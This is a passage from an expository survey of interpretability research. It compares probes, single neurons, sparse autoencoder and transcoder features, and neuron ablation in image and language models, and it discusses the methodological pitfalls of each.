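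*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal probe for the task only memorises words. The control score also depends on the layer. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on real tags with ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than with its first, but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on the control task grew from 26.0 to 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognise individual words more easily in the first layer.

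Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying in a particular hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

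### Concepts in images

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single channels with combinations of channels in AlexNet. They used 1,189 concepts from Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection, leaving out eight scenes that had no validation images. One task was to outline the concept within an image, which they could test for the 682 concepts that people had outlined. The other was to tell whether an image contained the concept.

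For the outlining task, they marked each channel's active positions using Network Dissection's threshold. They chose the channel with the highest IoU on training images and scored it on validation images. The combination was a weighted sum of these marks across all channels, with weights learned on the training images. For the classification task, they averaged each channel over the image and trained a linear probe on the averages.

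| Concepts for which the combination did at least as well as one channel | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining | 92% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Classification | 88% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 88% |

A combination of neurons often did much better than a single neuron. On the outlining task, combining channels raised scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with human labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. Even for simple concepts such as colours, scores rose up to fourfold.

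A combination could copy any single channel, so the cases where one channel did better don't show that it represents the concept better than any combination could. Most of the concepts in these cases had few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image, so the combination overfitted or did not train reliably. In the fifth layer, the combination classified 133 concepts worse than one channel did, and 103 of them had at most 20 training examples.

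Fong and Vedaldi tested how many channels a concept needs by retraining the probe on only the channels with the largest weights and varying their number. In the fifth layer, outlining scores peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, scenes needed about 15 channels, and most other types levelled off by 50. The outlining figures are rough, because the number of channels mostly doubled from one test to the next. The early peak for materials and parts may also reflect unstable training with more channels.

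The classification results probably exaggerate the advantage of combinations. The single channel tested was the one with the largest weight in the full probe, and another channel might classify better on its own. The outlining scores cover only images that contain the concept, so they don't penalize a channel or a combination for responding to images without it.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts had the same best channel. Some sharing is inevitable, because the first layer of their AlexNet has about 64 channels for 682 concepts, or 10.7 concepts per channel. The sharing was also uneven, which is more informative. About 15% of first-layer channels were the best at outlining at least 20 concepts, while a substantial share of the channels in later layers were not the best for any. Concepts that share a channel can be related. For example, one fifth-layer channel that responded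 to sheep, horses and cows seemed to detect the torsos of farm animals.

Fong and Vedaldi warn that research based on the strongest responses can favour easy cases that are "not necessarily representative of the average behavior". The best dog channel, for example, had an IoU of zero on many images of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. When they sampled images across the range of non-zero scores, the combination's outlines of dogs and aeroplanes made sense even for most of the low-scoring images, while the single channel's did so only for the higher-scoring ones.

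Channels that work well alone still matter to the combination. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, a channel's own IoU had a statistically significant correlation with its weight in the combination, with negative weights counted as zero. So a channel that detects dogs well is often a large part, but not all, of the network's direction for dogs.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, repeated the comparison on six newer vision networks, including transformers. In their EfficientNet example, one channel gave the worst outlines, 16 channels gave better ones and all the channels together gave the best. They argue that even a single combination per concept is too simple. When they fitted a separate combination to each image of a car, the combinations formed clusters for nearby and more distant cars. These combinations also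 scored higher, but each had an unfair advantage because it was scored on the image used to fit it.

### Concepts in text

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages, capital letters and facts about people, such as their occupation. The table gives average F1 scores on held-out data.

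| How they chose the neurons | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference of means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in a full probe with an L1 penalty | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones, and adding seven more chosen neurons raised the score by less than 0.1. So for many of these features, a single neuron does almost as well as a small group. The random neurons probably came from a shortlist of the 1,024 with the largest difference of means, so typical neurons may do even worse than those in the last row.

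The scores are somewhat too high, because Gurnee and colleagues used the held-out data to pick the best layer for each feature. The averages also hide features that need many neurons. When they probed for whether a statement was false, accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached roughly 90%. They suspect that even this probe was detecting the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

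As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, but parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. Some simple features became harder to read from one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model can replace one neuron for capitalised text with several narrower ones, such as one for abbreviations and one for constants in computer code.

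Their clearest example of a selective neuron responds to French. They found it by averaging each neuron's activation over whole passages of European Parliament text in nine languages. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they checked individual tokens and found it active on French tokens in general. Setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. The neuron also responds to French names in text in other languages, so it is hard to say exactly what its concept is.

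### Why an accurate neuron can still be polysemantic

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security". They compared passages ending in each phrase with passages in which one of its words appeared next to a different word. Many single neurons in the early layers separated the two groups almost perfectly. But in a broader collection of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

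The probe missed this because the researchers tested each neuron only on examples they had chosen. As with the dog neuron, the score also depends on how common the concept is. Each phrase ended a fifth of its test passages but is far rarer in ordinary text. There, even a neuron that fires on only 1% of other tokens would fire mostly on those tokens rather than on the phrase.

A group of polysemantic neurons can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond mostly to different things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. If each neuron fired on an independent random 1% of other phrases, all three would fire together on only one in a million. This kind of superposition suits two-word phrases because only one can end at any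 given token, so the model never has to represent two at once.

A neuron can also score high on a label that is too narrow. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, so the neuron probably responds to one broader concept that covers both.

Even if a concept needs several neurons, those neurons may not be polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found no need for a single "athlete" neuron, because separate neurons responded to athletes in different sports. Several of these neurons actually responded to the sport in general, and the apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

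### Problems with ranking neurons

Many studies rank neurons by the size of their weights in a probe trained on all neurons, then train another probe on the top *k* neurons and use its accuracy to judge the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) traces this ranking method to *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) and argues that the second probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the ranking.

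To separate the two, they paired three rankings with two kinds of probe. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow bell curves, and at each step added the neuron that most improved the probe's performance. The third used only the difference of means. They also tested random and reversed rankings. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

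Slightly more than half of the combinations gave misleading results. In some, the Gaussian probe did better with neurons chosen at random or from the bottom of a ranking than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In others, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian probe. A researcher who tested each probe only with its own ranking could therefore have preferred the worse ranking. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

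A large weight can mislead, as with the snow neuron, which gets one for cancelling a distraction. Small weights can mislead too, because if ten neurons carry the same information, a probe may spread the weight among them and make each look unimportant. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used probes and found that information about verbs is spread over many neurons, while information about interjections is concentrated in fewer. That contrast may be real, but the exact number of neurons depends partly on the method.

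Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons that a probe selects. For Spanish gender, they took the 50 neurons in layer 2 with the largest difference of means and shifted their activations from the average for one gender towards the average for the other. In 37% of cases, the model then predicted the same word with a different gender. Setting the same neurons to zero never had this effect. Ranking neurons by difference of means usually worked best for changing the model's output, but it usually did worse than the other two rankings on probe accuracy. The neurons that best reveal a property are therefore not always the ones that the model relies on most. The neurons in this study are the numbers that BERT passes between layers, and there is less reason to expect these to be selective than the MLP neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

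### Full probes against small sets of learned features

A probe can also use a small set of SAE features instead of single neurons or a whole layer. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes given 16 or 128 SAE features could do better than probes given the whole layer on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model from Google.

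An SAE probe was the best method on validation data for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score on test data. SAE probes also did not improve the average score when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak comparison. When SAE probes could use every token in a text but full probes could use only the last one, the SAE probes did better 19.6% of the time. When both could use every token, the SAE probes did better 8.7% of the time. The study did not test single neurons. Researchers can compare neurons and learned features more directly by running sparse probes on both neurons, with small activations set to zero, and transcoders, which learn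 features that reproduce what a layer computes.

Some single features were very accurate, but they had the same problems as single neurons. One distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Another detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test passages into French.

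## Are learned features more interpretable than neurons?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders learn thousands or millions of directions from a network's activations, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled French text to find a direction for French, these methods need no labels. This makes learned features the main alternative to neurons for describing a layer. Studies from 2023 and 2024 generally found them easier to interpret than neurons. Since 2025, researchers have found that much of the gap closes when they treat neurons the same way as learned features, though neurons are still harder to interpret at weaker activations and for very specific concepts.

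### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

An SAE turns a layer's activations *x* into a list of feature activations, then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. The activation of feature *i* is

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is a learned direction and *b*ᵢ a learned constant. If *b*ᵢ is negative, the feature stays at zero unless *x* points strongly in that direction. The reconstruction *x̂* is a constant plus the sum of *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all features, where *d*ᵢ is the direction that feature *i* adds to the output. Training minimises

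|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|.

The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate. The penalty, whose strength is λ, keeps most features at zero.

The earlier example of three colours and two neurons shows why this can undo superposition. Green is the point (−0.5, 0.87), so representing it with the two neurons takes a total activation of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A dictionary with one feature per colour needs a total of only 1. If colours usually appear one at a time, the penalty favours the dictionary with three features, even though the SAE isn't given the number of colours. But the formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the features, so their interpretability is a separate question.

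A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore play the same role as the MLP's neurons, which also read one direction and write another. Some SAEs and transcoders have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the *k* most active features on each token.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the SAEs may miss as much as a third of what the layer represents. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

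### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE learned only from text. Like the Jennifer Aniston cell, it is a hand-picked example, so the team also compared random features and neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 of each and used them to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. The features also scored higher when Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text that activated a unit matched the unit's description. When the researchers inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

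Random sampling rules out the explanation that only the showcase features are interpretable. But the features and neurons differed in more than how they were found. The SAE was applied to the residual stream, so one feature can combine contributions from many earlier layers, while a neuron belongs to a single layer. The features were also much sparser: fewer than 300 of a million were active per token, so the average feature was active on less than 0.03% of tokens. MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B are active on 10–25% of tokens. If Sonnet's neurons are similar, an explanation of a neuron has to cover far more text than an explanation of a feature.

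The team also checked whether the SAE's features merely duplicated individual neurons. For a random subset of features, they calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation over all tokens can be low even when a feature copies the upper end of a neuron's range. Suppose a feature is zero until a neuron passes a high threshold, then rises in step with it. If the feature is active on 0.1% of tokens and the neuron's activations follow a bell curve, their correlation is only 0.08. With a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, it is 0.13. The feature would count among the 82% even though the neuron completely determines its activation. Templeton and colleagues also compared some features with their most correlated neurons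 by eye and found almost no resemblance in meaning. That is better evidence, but when all the correlations are this low, the most correlated neuron may not be the one the feature copies.

Learned features share some of the faults of neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that the features they examined became less specific as their activation weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

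An SAE trained directly on an MLP's neurons would give a closer comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that many features from such SAEs were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could still have fewer usable features than neurons, because fewer than half of its features were active enough to test.

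### Human judgements in image models

The Claude comparison relied mostly on a language model as judge. For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people for experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They used the same task as Zimmermann and colleagues, with strongly and weakly activating images as examples.

For each of 80 neurons per model, they built a matching learned direction. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions, using a method that allows only positive weights. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

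| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar subjects in both sets of examples | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subjects in both sets of examples | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments matched the subjects of the images to make it harder for participants to answer by elimination. This almost doubled the advantage of learned directions in ResNet-50. The directions mattered at least as much to the models' decisions as the neurons did, so participants were recognising patterns that the networks use. The directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend.

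These experiments are good evidence that a neuron's top images often mix several patterns and that a combination of neurons can separate them. But they probably overstate how much more interpretable the directions are than neurons. The researchers chose each direction from ten candidates but had no such choice for the neuron. They also fitted the directions to images that could reappear in the test. A fairer experiment would fit the directions on one set of images and test people on another.

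ResNet-50 was significantly more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged learned directions, but not when they judged neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its learned directions were spread over more neurons.

Directions can be more interpretable than neurons without outnumbering them. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. A layer therefore has no more components than neurons. Participants in a user study found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important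 neurons.

Dey and colleagues also found that relatively few components explain much of the variance in AlexNet's activations. That part of the advantage is guaranteed, because no other set of *k* directions can capture more variance than the first *k* principal components. The user study's result was not guaranteed, but the study compared the most important units of each kind, not typical ones. AlexNet's channels matched far more concepts than random rotations of them did, so neurons can be much more interpretable than random directions and still less interpretable than carefully chosen ones.

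### Circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Another way to compare neurons with learned features is to count how many of each a model needs for a task. Arora and colleagues ran their test on singular and plural verbs with both neurons and SAE features. Their SAEs had eight times as many features as the layers they describe. Neurons had looked far worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons of this kind, but two changes closed the gap.

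The larger change was to measure neurons at a different point in the MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP first computes 14,336 activations, each with its own nonlinearity, and then mixes them into 4,096 outputs. Earlier work had used those outputs as the neurons. The outputs have no privileged basis, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of them, so a circuit that needs only one activation may need thousands of outputs. Switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

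The other change was a better estimate of each unit's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents". At each step it measures how steeply the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes with the activation, then multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. These slopes can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which freezes parts of the calculation, such as the attention pattern, at their values for the given sentence. The rest is linear, so one pass through the model gives the slope. They used this simplified model only to rank the units and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. RelP improved the neuron circuits considerably and the SAE feature circuits only slightly, so that both needed about the same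 number of units.

Finding a small circuit does not show that its neurons are selective. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chess, sentences about parents and athletes will not reveal its response to chess. The team's second example tests meaning more directly. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons were important. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the name of a capital. Earlier work had found the same groups among the learned features of a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer for five of the six groups. But the 23 neurons were only 9% of the important ones, and the team chose them for their descriptions, so the example provides little evidence about the other 234.

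### Thresholds and signs

SAE features are zero on most tokens by design, while neurons usually have some small activation. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made neurons equally sparse by keeping the ten most active neurons in a layer on each token and setting the others to zero. For the description score in the table, a language model described a unit from text that activated it, then predicted whether it would be active on new text. The probing score is the accuracy of classifiers that use only a few units.

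| Units in a middle layer | Description, Gemma 2 2B | Description, Llama 3.1 8B | Probing, Gemma 2 2B | Probing, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neuron activations | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Ten most active neurons only | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | not tested | 0.85 | not tested |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

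Thresholding the neurons' activations closed about 85% of the gap in description scores between neurons and SAE features. Much of the SAE's apparent advantage on this test therefore came from ignoring weak activations, which researchers can do with neurons without training an SAE.

When only ten neurons per token were kept, probing scores fell slightly below those of a network with random weights. The ten neurons also accounted for 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs. The thresholded neurons are therefore nearly as easy to describe as SAE features but account for much less of the layer's output. The random network was not thresholded, and a threshold might have raised its description score as well.

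One author also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing which was which. Fourteen neurons, 18 thresholded neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features seemed interpretable. Most of the transcoder's lead came from simple patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. For broader concepts, the four counts were between 8 and 11. With one rater and so few units, only the transcoder's overall lead is large enough to take seriously.

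*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied the threshold during training instead, so that the model learned to work with few active neurons. A language model's descriptions of 100 random neurons predicted whether they would be active on new text with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with about 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing gives 0.5, so the ordinary model's neurons were barely describable. Designers can therefore make a network's neurons much easier to describe by building in sparsity.

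Neurons differ from SAE features in another way, which is that they can be negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that researchers should treat the positive and negative ends of a neuron as two separate units, as Choi and colleagues did when they described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. In the MLPs of most recent open models, a strong activation is roughly the product of two numbers, *g* and *u*, each of which measures how far the input points in some direction. Because

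*gu* = ((*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²) / 4,

the activation is strongly positive when the input points along the sum of the two directions and strongly negative when it points along their difference. These combined directions are nearly perpendicular, so the two ends can respond to unrelated things. A test that treats them as one unit will find the neuron polysemantic even if each end is selective. A learned feature can't fail in this way, because it is never negative.

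### Transcoder features that nearly copy neurons

If neurons described a layer poorly, a transcoder free to learn any directions should mostly learn ones that differ from the neurons' directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in 13 public transcoders for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They called a feature a near copy of a neuron if the directions it reads and writes each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of that neuron. The table shows five of the 13 transcoders.

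| Model | Near copies among all features, later half of layers | Near copies among active features, earlier half | Near copies among active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |

In 11 of the 13 transcoders, near copies made up a larger share of active features in the later half of the model than in the earlier half. In seven, they made up at least half of the active features in the later layers.

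Ye and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite result. In a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, 66% of features had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3% had one above 0.9. The results differ largely because these percentages count every feature once, and near copies of neurons are a small part of the dictionary but are active much more often than other features. In one later layer of Gemma 3 4B, with a slightly looser definition, near copies were 9% of the features and 64% of the activations, so the average copy was active about 18 times as often as the average other feature. The 82% from Claude 3 Sonnet also gives every feature equal weight, however rarely it is active.

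The copies have similar weights to their neurons and also behave like them. In a sample of features from Gemma 3 4B, the neuron's activation predicted whether its matching feature would be active with a median AUC of 0.98. In the layer where Shabalin and Piotrowski compared rates, a copy was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. Such a feature depends almost entirely on its neuron but has a low correlation with it.

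However, a feature that nearly copies a neuron is not evidence that the neuron is selective. A transcoder is trained to reproduce a sum of contributions from neurons, and copying the neurons is an efficient way to do that whatever they respond to. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most, 93% of neurons had a feature that wrote in nearly the same direction once the dictionary was large enough. If almost every neuron gets a copy, having one doesn't distinguish selective neurons from the rest. SAEs trained on the same layer's output, which don't receive the MLP's input, had fewer copies. Even with a looser cosine threshold of 0.5, the copies accounted for only 19% of activations.

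The copies suggest that neurons are real units of the layer's computation, but the evidence for many other features is weaker. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how each transcoder's output responds to small changes in its input and compared this with the original MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the near copies alone matched the MLP as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only 0.05. In one type of transcoder, these other features also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that the output directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had barely moved by the time its reconstructions stopped improving.

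Some of the other features recur across training runs, so they are not all accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With one training method, about half or more of the features that appeared in both transcoders were near copies of neurons, depending on dictionary size. With another, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 were near copies. Something other than the neurons must have led both transcoders to learn the remaining 54,000 or more, and the researchers do not know what.

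### Strong activations, weak activations and word pairs

Even with signs separated and a threshold applied, the result depends on which activations a test includes. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which group a further excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, the model did about equally well with neurons and transcoder features. When they came from across the range, it did noticeably worse with neurons than with features. Neurons are therefore about as selective as learned features at their strongest activations but more polysemantic at weaker ones.

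In one example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active and none is dedicated to red. A transcoder, by contrast, has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red.

The difference is much larger for word pairs such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs and searched the first six layers for the single unit that best separated each pair from text containing only one of its words. The text that activated that unit most contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma 3 4B transcoder and in none for neurons.

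Probing would not have revealed this, because with eight units per pair, the average AUC in each of the six layers was 0.98 to 0.99 for neurons and 0.988 to 0.996 for the transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few polysemantic neurons can identify a pair almost perfectly even though each responds more strongly to other things.

The 75.6% is not typical of transcoders either. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for one transcoder and 2.6% for another with a similar AUC but a different training method. Near copies of neurons also tend to be rarer in the early layers, so this test may show neurons at their worst. The number of units probably matters too. Gemma 4 26B divides each MLP into many small groups of neurons and uses only a few groups per token. It has around 90,000 neurons in these groups per layer, compared with about 10,000 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Its neurons passed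 the test for 20.1% of pairs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did better than transcoder features on broader concepts. They trained probes for the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, and neurons had the higher average AUC in all nine comparisons with a transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the best single neuron averaged 0.88 and the best single transcoder feature 0.85. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAEs and transcoders were slightly better than neurons at probing. The two studies used different tasks and dictionaries. Ye and colleagues also tested one layer at a time, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used whichever layer did best on the test data for each task. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that the neurons that did best may merely correlate with a concept and respond most strongly to something else.

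### What an equal comparison requires

For a fair comparison, researchers should take neurons from inside an MLP and learned features from a transcoder for the same MLP, so that both have access to the same information. They should separate the two ends of each neuron and keep equal numbers of neurons and features active on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend about 64 neurons. Researchers should also use examples from across the activation range of both sets, and repeat the same steps, including the threshold, on a network with random weights.

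The number of units is harder to equalise. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder has 262,000 features per layer, compared with 20,480 neuron ends, so a search for the best unit for a concept has about 13 times as many candidates among the features. Taking random samples of each avoids that problem but raises another, because a random feature is usually rarely active. Sampling units in proportion to how often they are active would show how interpretable a layer's typical activity is, rather than its typical unit.

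Interpretability scores also need to appear alongside a measure of what each description leaves out, though the choice of measure affects which method does better. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a model's MLPs with their most active neurons plus a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, but the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. Their study comes closest to an equal comparison, but it used only automated judges. The largest human study, by Colin and colleagues, tested image models with a different kind of dictionary.

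## Do networks depend on their selective neurons?

Selectivity describes how a neuron responds to inputs, but whether the neuron matters depends on what later layers do with its activation. A neuron can respond to every dog and nothing else, yet have no effect on the output if the next layer's weights on it are all zero. A network may also have ten such neurons and work just as well with nine. Researchers test whether a network depends on a neuron by ablating it, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and measuring how much the network's performance on test data falls.

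### Removing class-selective neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated neurons one at a time, setting each to zero, and compared the damage with the neuron's class selectivity index. They tested three image classifiers, a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

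In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating others. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so ablating selective neurons did less damage. Depth probably explains part of this, because later layers had more selective neurons and ablating any neuron there did less damage. But ablating selective neurons also did less damage than ablating others within the early layers.

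Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well to new images depend less on individual neurons. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. As the researchers removed neurons, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their neurons less selective.

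From this, they suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful. The evidence is indirect, because they compared networks by removing neurons in random order, which shows how much a network depends on its neurons in general rather than on the selective ones.

### Damage to a single class

A selective neuron can matter a great deal for one class and barely affect overall accuracy. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the test images, so if removing a neuron made the network fail on every image of one class and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing a neuron that helps slightly with every class could easily lower overall accuracy by more.

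Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet that classifies 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The more selective a neuron was, the less its removal tended to lower overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but the more it tended to lower accuracy on the worst-affected class.

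In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons, when removed individually, lower accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of this is luck, because each neuron's figure is its largest loss among 365 classes, with 200 test images per class. If removing a neuron changed whether the network was right on 5% of images, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would still typically lose about 5 points. Luck may therefore inflate the number of neurons with losses above 10 points, but it can't explain a loss of 23.

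Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found larger effects when they removed groups of neurons. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau (2024) report in *Neuron Interpretation* that removing the snow neuron alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The table shows the effect of removing more neurons, measured on images not used for the ranking.

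| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other places (guessing = 50%) | Naming the right place out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced the network's average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

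These neurons matter for more than one class each. If the network failed on every ski resort, its accuracy over all 365 classes would fall by at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the 0.7-point loss in the table must come from other classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the neurons that match a concept best tend to be important for many classes. A snow neuron can help the network recognise any snowy place, so it may be much more selective for snow than for any one class. Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for classes and cautioned that their results might not extend to other features.

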